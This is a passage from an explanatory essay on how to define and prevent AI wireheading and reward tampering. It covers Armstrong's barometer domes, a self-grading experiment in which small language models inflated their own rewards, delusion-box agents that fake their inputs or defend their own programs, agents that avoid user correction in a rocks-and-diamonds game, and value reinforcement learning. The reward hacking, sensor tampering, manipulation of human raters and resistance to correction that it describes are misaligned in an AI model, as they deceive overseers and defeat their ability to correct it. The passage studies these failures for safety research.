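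But the test works only if "the state" means the atmosphere alone. If the state includes every physical fact, it includes the domes, the air inside them and the settings of the barometers, which together determine the readings. Building the domes then counts as a task-focused action, and so does resetting the barometers. Everitt and colleagues notice the same problem. A camera with a picture held in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so they define tampering by the relevant features of the world, not by its full state. Somebody has to choose those features, because the formula can't determine which ones are relevant.

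Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news stories. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

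The effect was largest for summaries. Under Selfgrade, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest. On film reviews, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

A good part of the inflation in summaries is therefore not wireheading, because it appears even when the grade doesn't affect the reward. Some of it may also come from the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and can therefore be low for a decent summary. Comparing the two conditions is more informative because both use the same self-grading prompt. Making the grade count toward the reward added about 0.37 to the gap. This is good evidence that control of the reward caused some of the inflation,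 though only in two small models with a very simple way to cheat.

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent maximising its observed reward will always prefer to wirehead if the wireheading action is available in every state and earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most some lower amount r per step. Wireheading is then better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future.

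Whether the self-grading models wireheaded depends on the definition. Under Armstrong's they did, because the grade was a narrow channel for measuring quality and stopped measuring it. Under Everitt's they arguably did not, because wireheading requires tampering. The experimenters made the grade the reward and allowed a grade of 1, so the models seem to have gamed a bad reward function. A rule against tampering with the reward process might not have covered this behavior, but "grade your work honestly" would have.

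### The growing domes

Armstrong accepts that no definition of wireheading can be perfectly sharp, and he uses the domes to show it. A machine that builds a small dome round every barometer is wireheading, but one that builds a single dome round the planet and pumps in air is not, because it really has raised the pressure of the atmosphere. If the small domes grow to cover fields, then cities, then countries, and finally merge, the machine stops wireheading somewhere along the way, but at no particular size.

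How "narrow" a channel is depends on the goal as well as the channel, so the boundary of wireheading moves from case to case. Armstrong thinks the boat in CoastRunners was probably not wireheading, because its world was small and its designers wanted it to go round hitting targets, though not in that way. He would be readier to call it wireheading if a program found a similar trick in SimCity, a game about building and running a city. The score there is supposed to reflect tax revenue, population, amenities and much else, so a trick with one small part of the game would be narrow by comparison.

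Yampolskiy would probably still count the boat as wireheading. His list of ways for a machine to wirehead includes finding a simple action that gives an immediate reward and repeating it forever, which he compares to scripts that collect points in online games.

Examples from schools also differ by degree. Armstrong says that teaching to the test is not usually wireheading, since teachers would drill skills and have pupils memorise facts anyway. Yampolskiy's list of human wireheading includes students who copy assignments from better students. Schools that drill only last year's questions, or questions someone has heard will come up, fall between these two cases. Along this range, the test measures less and less of what the pupils know, but there is no obvious point at which the school has taken control of it.

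A commenter under Armstrong's post denied that the domes show any real vagueness. A machine builds whatever its utility function ranks highest, and a small change in that function can abruptly change the best plan. The commenter argued that one fairly simple utility function leads to small domes and another to a single large one, but no reasonably simple function in between leads to medium-sized domes, so the puzzling cases would never come up.

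A small model, which is not the commenter's, shows how this could work. Let x be the share of the atmosphere under domes, from almost 0 to 1. Every barometer has a dome whatever the value of x, so the readings always earn full marks. The machine scores a plan by

U(x) = w + (1 − w)x − cx

Here w is the weight the machine gives to the readings, 1 − w is the weight it gives to the atmosphere as a whole, and c is the amount subtracted from the score for covering the whole planet. The score changes linearly with x, so the best plan is always the smallest or largest possible x. Suppose c is 0.3. If w is 0.8, extending the domes lowers the score, so the machine builds the smallest domes it can. If w is 0.6, extending them raises the score, so it covers the planet. The best plan switches directly from the smallest domes to full coverage as w falls below 0.7.

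The best plan can jump, as the commenter says, but the jump depends on the cost rising in a straight line. More likely, the machine would use the easy sites first, and each further stretch of dome would cost more than the last. If the cost is cx², with c at 0.5 and w at 0.6, the best value of x is 0.4, and the machine covers two-fifths of the atmosphere. That function is hardly more complicated than the linear one. A machine told to raise the pressure where people live might also build domes the size of cities, and that goal can be stated in a few words.

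The reply has a worse problem once the machine has a rule to follow, because the rule can make a borderline case the best plan. A machine that optimizes only for the readings and the cost builds tiny domes. Suppose an engineer decides that domes covering less than a tenth of the atmosphere count as wireheading, and forbids them. The machine will then cover exactly a tenth, because that is the cheapest permitted plan. Wherever the engineer sets the threshold, a machine of this kind will build domes that just meet it.

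The commenter's point therefore removes some of the vagueness, but mostly for machines that care about the atmosphere itself, which will often be far from the boundary and don't need the instruction. It helps less with machines that care only about the readings, which do need it.

The threats in Armstrong's list also shade gradually into acceptable behavior. A machine that gets its reward from people can threaten them, flatter them, put them in a good mood, or please them by doing good work. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". They would count this as tampering if the intended task is to show people useful content. But useful content affects people's emotions too, so it is hard to say how much influence is too much.

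Another commenter suggested a definition based on the goal the machine has learned, regardless of the size of the domes. During training on the pressure task, a machine might learn any of several goals that all earn a high reward at first. If the goal is high pressure near barometers, the machine will build domes, or perhaps destroy all the barometers but one and drop that one into Jupiter. If the goal is high readings, it will tamper with the instruments. The machine is wireheading only if its goal has something to do with its own workings, such as the number in its reward counter. This definition explains why similar machines would behave so differently, but an engineer would have to find out a machine's goal before applying it. The commenter also admitted that "something to do with" is fuzzy.

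### Why Everitt stopped using the word

Everitt told Armstrong that he had moved away from the term "wireheading" because the alternatives are clearer. Anyone can see roughly what "reward function tampering" means, and how it differs from "observation tampering", without looking up a definition. Everitt thought Armstrong had captured what people usually mean by wireheading, and rephrased it as tampering with the measurement of the goal.

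This is a good reason, and it largely answers the complaint that the word is ambiguous. An engineer could replace "don't wirehead yourself" with separate rules about the reward function, the observations and the people who give feedback, then check whether the machine can follow each one. Separate rules do much less to fix vagueness. Tampering with the input means going beyond an intended range of variation, and designers have rarely decided exactly where that range ends. In their looser summary, Everitt and colleagues describe both kinds of tampering as influencing something "inappropriately", so somebody still has to judge what is inappropriate.

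One reader asked Armstrong why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking. The reader argued that every case can be fixed with a reward function that matches the real goals, or with a set of functions whose weights decline, so that abusing any one of them soon stops being rewarding. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. Africa and Ting agree. A reward function that specifies the wrong goal needs to be specified better, whereas an agent that can control its own reward signal needs a design that removes that control. A better specification wouldn't have helped their self-grading models, which could have given themselves full marks on any task.

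The narrower term excludes gaming, so it leaves out the carbon dioxide, boat and school cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they deal with tampering and leave the problem of specifying a good reward function to others. If the designers have asked for the wrong thing, a machine that obeys every rule against tampering will still carry it out. For example, the weather machine could leave its counter, wire, barometers and supervisors alone and still fill the air with carbon dioxide.

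## Why the definition depends on what the designers wanted

Filling the air with carbon dioxide counts as a failure only because the designers wanted air that people could breathe. What counts as wireheading also depends on what the designers wanted. This makes a rule against it hard to write, because an engineer must first know what they wanted, and with that knowledge might not need the rule.

### The tester and the inspector

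The clearest example comes from Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). A team builds a machine and asks a tester to press a button if the machine seems to be behaving well. The machine's reward depends entirely on whether he presses the button, and the machine tricks him into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, because the team wanted good behavior and used the button only to measure it.

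Now suppose the visitor is a meddlesome government inspector, and the team wants him to press the button so that he will go away. The machine tricks him into pressing it. Its software and behavior are the same as before, but this time it has done what the team wanted. Armstrong calls this efficiency, not wireheading, because pressing the button is no longer a proxy for anything else. Deceiving the inspector may still be wrong, but not because it is wireheading. His later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, makes the same point about games. If two machines compete for the highest score and the designers of one don't care how it wins, that machine isn't wireheading when it takes control of the score.

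Therefore, no test can identify wireheading from the machine's code and acts alone. The code and acts are the same for the tester and the inspector, so the test would give the same result for both, and one result would be wrong. Including the surroundings in the test might help, since an inspector probably carries a badge. But the team could change its mind about a visitor while everything in the room stayed the same, and then this test would fail too.

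However, the two machines in the example can share the same software only because neither contains information about what the button is for. If the team stored an accurate statement of the button's purpose in each machine, the software would differ and a test could use that difference. So the test needs information about what the designers wanted, but that information could be inside the machine.

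Philosophers have made a similar argument about calculators. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains it with an operation called "quus", invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose a machine that has never handled a number as high as 57 answers "5" when someone enters 68 and 57. It may have broken down while adding, or it may have computed quus correctly. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents Kripke's point that people can recognize a breakdown only if they already assume which function the machine computes.

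Several of Feser's readers objected that anyone who understood the circuits could predict the answer. Another reader replied with the example of a pocket calculator that shows "Error" for sums above about 10⁹⁹. An engineer can confirm from the circuits that it will do this, but can't tell from them whether the calculator is failing at addition or succeeding at an operation that includes the error message. The argument about wireheading needs only the modest point that an engineer can learn from the circuits what a machine will do, but not what it is for. Kripke was attacking a theory of the mind, and his conclusion is much more ambitious and disputed.

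Software engineering already works on roughly this basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* places the intention behind a program outside the computational system, and says that a program malfunctions when it departs from its specification. In its example, customers want an app that stops annoying calls from call centres, and the specification requires a blacklist of call-centre numbers. If a hospital uses a call centre to confirm appointments, an app that blocks the hospital meets the specification but fails the customers. Developers revise specifications that turn out not to express what clients wanted, but they can't discover the mistake by reading the code.

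### Heroin and "true utility"

In an online discussion of the utility-gap definition, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people and machines wirehead in different senses. When a person wireheads, one part of the personality, usually the part that wants simple pleasure, gets what it wants at the expense of the others. A wireheading machine has no such internal conflict. It does exactly what its programmers defined it to do, and it counts as wireheaded only by their intentions and ideals.

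If this is right, appealing to the machine's own goals won't stop it from wireheading. Telling an addict to "do what you really want" may help them quit, but a machine whose only goal is a high score will take that as a reason to continue. Yudkowsky seems to have had machines with an explicit utility function in mind. A machine trained on examples could pick up several conflicting tendencies, which would weaken the contrast with people.

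Others in the discussion argued about what a heroin user's "true utility" is. One commenter objected to a definition of wireheading that leaves out people who want only pleasure, because it could exclude a man who has a wire put into his brain. He also asked how anyone could know a person's true utility function, or even whether the person had one.

Another commenter defended the definition with the example of Stan, who loves his family but mistakenly believes that he values their safety only because it makes him happy. A mad scientist offers either to kill the family and make Stan believe they are alive, or to give them a billion dollars and make him believe they are dead. Acting on his mistaken belief, Stan has them killed, which the commenter counted as wireheading. The example is persuasive mainly because the commenter stipulates what Stan really wants, which nobody can look up for a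 real heroin user.

The same commenter suggested counting only the desires that a person endorses, which would exclude the craving of an addict who cries while injecting himself. He admitted that endorsement comes in degrees, and that people sometimes endorse foolish ideals which their other desires rightly resist. A reader of Armstrong's post commented that heroin use feels from the inside like getting what you want. Armstrong replied that addicts often prefer not to take the drug. He described himself as addicted to the news, and said he had done things even though he knew before, during and after that he didn't want to do them.

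A machine is an easier case in one respect, because it has designers and an engineer can ask them what they wanted. But designers can be mistaken about what they want, as Stan was. A team that wants the inspector gone today might, after an accident, wish he had stayed. A definition based on the designers' wishes therefore has to specify whether it means the wishes they express or the ones they would have on reflection, because the same act could count as wireheading under one and not the other.

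### Redundant or impossible to specify

The dependence on the designers' wishes leads to a dilemma for anyone who wants to ban wireheading:

1. An act is wireheading only if it departs from the goal the designers intended.
2. The designers either can or cannot specify that goal for the machine.
3. If they can, they should give the machine that goal. Wireheading would then defeat the machine's own goal, so the ban would be redundant.
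4. If they cannot, they cannot specify the ban either, because the ban refers to the goal.

The button example is good support for the claim that whether an act is wireheading depends on the goal the designers intended. The rest of the argument is weaker because it relies on the assumptions that a goal is either fully specified or not specified at all, and that a ban is useful only if it forbids all wireheading and nothing else.

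### When a partial specification is enough

Armstrong thinks that a rule against wireheading needs "at least a partial specification" of what people want. He thinks the same is true of other safety properties, such as low impact, which means that a machine changes little in the world beyond its task.

*Simplified preferences needed* gives the example of a machine with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and the fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light. People would say the war has the higher impact, but a utility function could assign an enormous loss to a yellow light and none to a war, and by that standard the war would be the low-impact choice. No machine can have a low impact by every possible standard, so somebody has to say which changes matter. For example, a household robot should avoid smashing vases but can disturb the convection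 currents in the room.

This partial specification is still much less than a theory of what is good. People with very different moral and political views can agree about the vases, and Armstrong concludes that the partial specification is "strictly easier" than the full one. But he also thinks, from his own failed attempts, that specifying what matters is much harder than the rest of the problem. One commenter thought Armstrong was asking for too much formality, and that informal reasoning can justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

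A cold store shows how a partial specification can work. A machine gets a reward whenever the thermometer on the wall reads between 2 and 8 degrees, which it could achieve by running the cooler or by packing ice around the thermometer. The engineer adds a rule that the machine must not do anything that makes the reading differ from the air temperature in the middle of the room by more than one degree. The machine can then use the cooler to bring both to 5 degrees, but it breaks the rule if it uses ice to bring the reading to 5 while the room stays at 15. An inspector can check whether the machine obeyed the rule by using a second thermometer, and the engineer doesn't need to know whether the store holds vaccines or cheese, or why anyone wants them cold.

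The rule will sometimes forbid an act that isn't wireheading, such as packing ice round the thermometer to test an alarm, but the machine could ask for permission with little trouble. Similarly, a rule against tricking anyone into pressing the button would wrongly forbid tricking the inspector, which the team wanted, but it would also stop the machine from tricking the tester. Armstrong's example proves that a test based on code and acts must make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that those mistakes must be serious.

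A partial specification works much less well when the instrument is a person. Suppose a tutoring program gets its reward from pupils' ratings of their lessons. The engineer can forbid it to edit the ratings, but it could still raise them by praising the pupils or setting easier exercises. A rule that the ratings must stay accurate doesn't help until somebody decides what they should measure. Praise may improve what the ratings measure if the designers want pupils to enjoy mathematics and keep studying it, but it may corrupt the measurement if they want pupils to learn algebra. The engineer could say what the thermometer measured without saying why that mattered, but saying what the ratings measure means specifying most of the goal.

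Everitt and colleagues describe an intermediate case. An agent has to learn whether its users want it to gather rocks or diamonds, and finds it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. A rule against all changes to the reward function would prevent this, but would also prevent the users from correcting the agent. The engineer therefore has to specify who may make a change and by what process. This is more than the engineer had to specify for the thermometer, but it doesn't require knowing whether the users prefer rocks or diamonds.

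### Limiting the damage without knowing the goal

Designers may also be able to limit a failure without specifying the goal that defines it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. An agent is reward hacking if it optimizes the proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation where the true reward rises as total commuting time falls, a program would be reward hacking if it scored well on its proxy but made journeys longer than they are with human drivers.

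This definition refers to the true reward, but the remedy requires much less information about it. The agent learns to increase the proxy reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), this guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, even though the true reward stays hidden. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, a bound of this kind is

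G ≥ (P − D√(1 − r²)) / r

G is the gain in true reward, P is the gain in proxy reward, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. D, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's behavior has moved from the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and P is 1. If D is 1, G must be at least 0.5. If D is 2, the lower bound on G falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have decreased.

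An agent that stays close to a base policy in which nobody touches the sensors will rarely touch them, even if it has no concept of wireheading. This is a serious problem for the claim that designers must specify the goal before they can prevent wireheading. But they still need to know something about the goal, because estimating r means comparing the proxy with what they want in a sample of ordinary cases. The method also discourages useful plans that are very different from anything the base policy does, and a generally intelligent machine is valuable partly because it can find such plans.

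### Why a redundant ban might still help

The other half of the dilemma, that a ban adds nothing once the designers can specify the goal, holds only if the machine pursues that goal. A machine that maximizes its reward may pursue the reward instead, as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did. One possible solution is value reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats its reward as evidence about the intended goal.

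The ban could also be useful if the stated goal is slightly wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose that one stated goal in twenty contains an error that leads the machine to tamper with its measurements, and that a rough ban prevents 60% of this tampering. The chance of tampering then falls from 5% to 2%. A bank reasons the same way when it tells its clerks to be honest but still counts the money in the till. If the stated goal is exactly right, however, a rough ban blocks some legitimate acts without any benefit.

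The ban helps less if it contains the same mistake as the goal. Suppose the hospital's engineers define a recovery as an entry in the patient's records, and then forbid the program to record a recovery that hasn't happened. If the ban uses the same definition, a false entry counts as a recovery, so the program can never break the ban. It would be more useful to require the records to match a doctor's findings from examining a random sample of patients, because those findings don't depend on the engineers' definition.

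## Designs meant to prevent wireheading without an instruction

A machine that gains nothing from wireheading doesn't need a rule against it, so several researchers have tried to change how a machine chooses its actions instead of listing acts for it to avoid. If one of these designs works, the objection is much weaker, because engineers could prevent wireheading without defining it.

### The delusion box

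Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out which kinds of agent would wirehead if it were easy. They gave each agent the delusion box that Hibbard later used as his example of faked input. At every step, the agent acts on the world and sends the box a program that turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. The box initially leaves observations unchanged.

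The worry was not entirely new. According to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau modelled four agents on AIXI, each valuing something different:

- The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward signal, which is part of what it observes.
- The goal-seeking agent values observations that fit a fixed description, and prefers to get them soon.
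- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out as many theories about its environment as possible.

All of them except the knowledge-seeking agent use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent programs it to show the maximum reward of 1, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box at the latest when

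P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be only about 67% sure.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it still wireheads. It judges success by its observations alone, so it fakes them whenever that takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent sets the box to show something monotonous, which it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone because it learns little about the outside world from a display it programmed itself.

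Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But this agent avoids the delusion box only because its particular goal is knowledge, which fake observations can't provide. It would be a poor choice for running a hospital, because it might learn more from an unusual epidemic than from healthy patients.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose own code the environment can change. Under certain conditions, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival, because losing its program is the only thing that could interrupt its perfect reward. A wireheading machine might therefore defend itself instead of sitting idle. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these results are informal arguments about ideal agents. The results also assume that using the delusion box is easy and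 has no drawbacks.

### Judging plans by present goals

A common reply is that a capable agent would refuse to wirehead because it judges every plan by its current goals. Omohundro's example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a chess machine whose utility function is the number of games it will win. It keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise that count directly. But it predicts that a machine that spends its time raising the count will win fewer games, so it rejects the plan and tries to avoid becoming such a machine.

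Omohundro adds that the machine's model must represent "games of chess" and "winning" correctly, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting this condition. If the utility function refers to the counter instead, the machine will raise the counter, like Tyler's prime-number machine.

Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which Yampolskiy quotes, ranks possible histories of its future actions and observations by its present utility function. It has no reason to rewrite that function, since the resulting histories would score badly by the present one. If it covers its camera with a pleasant picture, the history includes the act of covering it as well as the picture, and a well-designed utility function would give no credit for what the camera then shows. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent lacked this protection because its utility function depended only on observations.

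Hibbard made a similar proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and its utility function scores the state of the world as the model represents it. A delusion box changes what the agent observes but not what it believes is happening outside the box, so using one doesn't raise the score. Designers often define utility functions over models they have written themselves. Hibbard's contribution was to define one over a model the agent has yet to learn, which requires some assumptions about the environment.

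Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. He cares about his health and his wife, and he predicts that addiction would stop him caring about them. He accepts that the design needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

This answer is reasonable for crude mistakes, but an agent can have an excellent model of the world and a utility function that refers to the wrong part of it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a utility function that scores each state of the world by the reward the agent's sensor would report there. An agent with this function will tamper with the sensor no matter how good its model is.

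Hibbard later argued that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he proposes that machines learn human values statistically. This creates a new problem, because a machine could then score well by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. His remedy is to judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, the machine would score a plan to drug everyone into contentment next year by what people want today.

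### Yampolskiy's 99% estimate

Yampolskiy thinks the reply about present goals assumes too much foresight. He considers 99% accuracy in predicting the consequences of changing a reward function superhuman, but an agent with that accuracy would still get one decision in a hundred wrong and make an unsafe change. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on.

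If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all n decisions right is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 37% for 100 decisions and about 0.004% for 1,000, so the machine would almost certainly make an error long before it reached a trillion.

But the 99% applies only to decisions about changing the reward function, while the trillions include decisions of every kind. A machine might adjust a motor millions of times for each time it considers changing its goals. Even so, an agent that made one decision a day about changing its reward function would make its first mistake after about 100 days on average.

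Some mistakes are also safe. Rejecting a harmless change usually does little harm, and a cautious agent would mostly make this kind of mistake. Errors also tend to have common causes, so an agent that understands one kind of change will probably judge it correctly every time. In the extreme case where all its judgments are right or wrong together, it has a 99% chance of never making a mistake.

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody checks changes to the reward function. Such a change may be impossible to reverse, because the agent will judge any proposal to change back by its new goals, and that is a good reason to check it much more carefully than an ordinary decision. Suppose an agent considers one unsafe change a day, and three independent checks each miss 1% of them. One unsafe change in a million would get past all three, so the first would get through after about 2,700 years on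 average. But if the checks all rely on the same model of the world, they will probably share its mistakes, and the average wait could be much closer to 100 days.

The estimate is therefore a good argument against letting a machine revise its own goals without supervision, but a poor argument that the machine will inevitably wirehead. Yampolskiy also suggests that a machine might realize its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general, and then choose easier ones. Omohundro's chess machine seems to have no reason to do this, since its utility function gives credit only for winning at chess.

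### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea of present goals to agents with a reward function that can change. They call the design current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, whatever function produces them:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The new agent, planning at step k, scores all future states with the function it has at step k:

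Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ and Θₖ are the settings of the reward function at steps t and k.

Their example is a small game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, the reward is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with these reversed. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, both settings change to the intended values. Two other squares each switch one setting between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them.

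Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. An ordinary agent switches the diamond setting to +1, leaves the rock setting at +1, and pushes all three objects into the goal area, earning 3 points a step. The users value a diamond at +1 and a rock at −1, so the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to them.

An agent that plans with its current reward function scores the same plan using the settings in place at the start. The two rocks earn 2 points and the diamond loses 1, for a total of 1. Pushing in only the rocks would earn 2, so the agent has no reason to tamper with the diamond setting.

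This agent still has the wrong goal, and whether it accepts correction depends on how it treats future changes to its reward function. One version accounts for how a new function would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user, whose correction would make it stop collecting rocks. The other plans as if it will always use its current function, even though it won't. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects the diamond.

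| Agent | Final contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Reward by the users' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Two rocks and a diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that never touches its settings can therefore do worse for the users than the one that tampers. The version that ignores changes is clearly better in this game, but it may spend time pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again. It is also indifferent to tampering, so it would walk over a switching square if one lay on the shortest route to a rock. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

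The argument from Everitt and colleagues holds even if the agent is capable of tampering, but it assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the version that plans for changes, the argument also assumes that altering the function won't reveal anything useful, such as how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later experiments, possibly on a test platform called REALab, to show whether practical versions behave as the theory predicts.

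### Protecting the inputs

Planning with the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false data. In another version of the game, the agent sees only nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view. The designers' reward function is unchanged, but it counts the fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies, one of which is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In this game, a reward function could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops, so tampering would earn it nothing. But anyone who can write such a function already knows the solution and could program it directly.

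The other remedy, from Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it sees. The agent saw the real diamonds before it added any fakes, and it can clear its view again. A model that predicts the agent's future observations therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds, and the reward function can count those.

This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behavior with the second. The internal state of a neural network is much harder to read than two numbers. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent can get a high reward by entering them. A change in the agent's ontology, the categories it uses to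 describe the world, could cause a similar misreading.

Giving the agent and the reward function separate cameras could make wireheading more likely. If they share a camera, an agent that fakes the image also blinds itself, which gives it some reason not to fake it. An agent with its own camera can fake the reward function's image and still see its surroundings.

### Value reinforcement learning

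Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is probably the strongest counterexample to the objection. The agent treats its reward as evidence about what its designers want, and a constraint prevents it from manufacturing that evidence. The constraint can be stated without referring to sensors, counters or any other part of the machine, and without listing wireheading acts.

In their model, an agent takes an action a, which leads to a state of the world s. Someone with the true utility function u*, such as a chess judge, gives the state an "inner reward" ř = u*(s). The agent sees only r = d(ř), where d represents any change to the signal before it reaches the agent. If nobody has tampered with the signal, r equals ř. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always report a win, r is 1 whatever the judge decided.

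The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that an action leads to a state, and B(r | s) is the probability of seeing a reward in that state. C covers what is good: C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of state s is r. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

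The sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief in u after seeing reward r in state s.

This formula alone doesn't prevent wireheading. Once the agent has seen a reward of 1, it keeps only the utility functions that give the state a value of 1, so the average value it assigns to the state is also 1. It therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

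Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess example in which the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the utility function u₁, which assigns −1 to a loss, and 1/3 to u₂, which assigns +1 to a loss. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. The agent would take the false report as proof that losing is good, so it gives the plan a value of 1.

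The constraint allows an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The reward the agent expects to see has to match what it believes about the state's value. An honest action passes this test, because an agent that is unsure whether a state is good will be equally unsure what an honest judge will say about it. Tampering usually fails because it makes the agent sure of the reward while it remains unsure whether the state is good. In the chess example, the agent believes there is a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1, but with a fixed sensor it is certain to see a 1, so the constraint rules out the plan.

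Everitt and Hutter's theorem states that for the actions that remain, the value formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward r drops out because, by Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Under the constraint, multiplying by B(r | s) cancels the denominator, and summing over r leaves only C(u). The agent therefore can't gain by choosing actions for the reward signal they will produce. In the chess example, losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing.

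The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Wireheading is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

The theorem removes the agent's incentive to wirehead, but wireheading can still happen. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the agent expected a 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter think such cases are unlikely to matter, because tampering usually takes effort and the agent gains nothing from it. The constraint also doesn't stop someone else from tampering with the agent.

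The toy model used to test the design had 20 states, one for each combination of five world conditions and four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, always report −3, or always report the maximum of 3. The agent could go directly to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent could choose only from the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states where the sensor was accurate. The experiment shows that the mathematics can work in a program, but it is far too small to show that the method would work in a realistic environment.

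The constraint would also handle Armstrong's domes, at least in principle. An agent that puts domes round the barometers can be almost certain of a high reading, whatever size the domes are. If it is only 70% sure that the designers would value air under domes, the two probabilities don't match, and the constraint forbids it to build them. Nobody has to decide at what size building domes stops being wireheading, because the boundary depends on the agent's own uncertainty. The boundary will be a good one only if the agent's beliefs are good.

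### What value reinforcement learning assumes

The two sets of beliefs must agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal. Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers find a few states where they know the signal is accurate, ask what rewards the agent expects there, and infer a prior over utility functions from the answers. Their toy model had seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, and two well-chosen states were enough to infer the prior. A realistic set of utility functions would be vastly larger, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a robust prior for it.

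The set also has to include a utility function close to what the designers want, and the agent should give little weight to functions that value the reported reward itself. Such functions fit every reward the agent sees, accurate or not. An agent that gives them enough weight could wirehead while obeying the constraint, because it would believe that its designers want a high reported reward.

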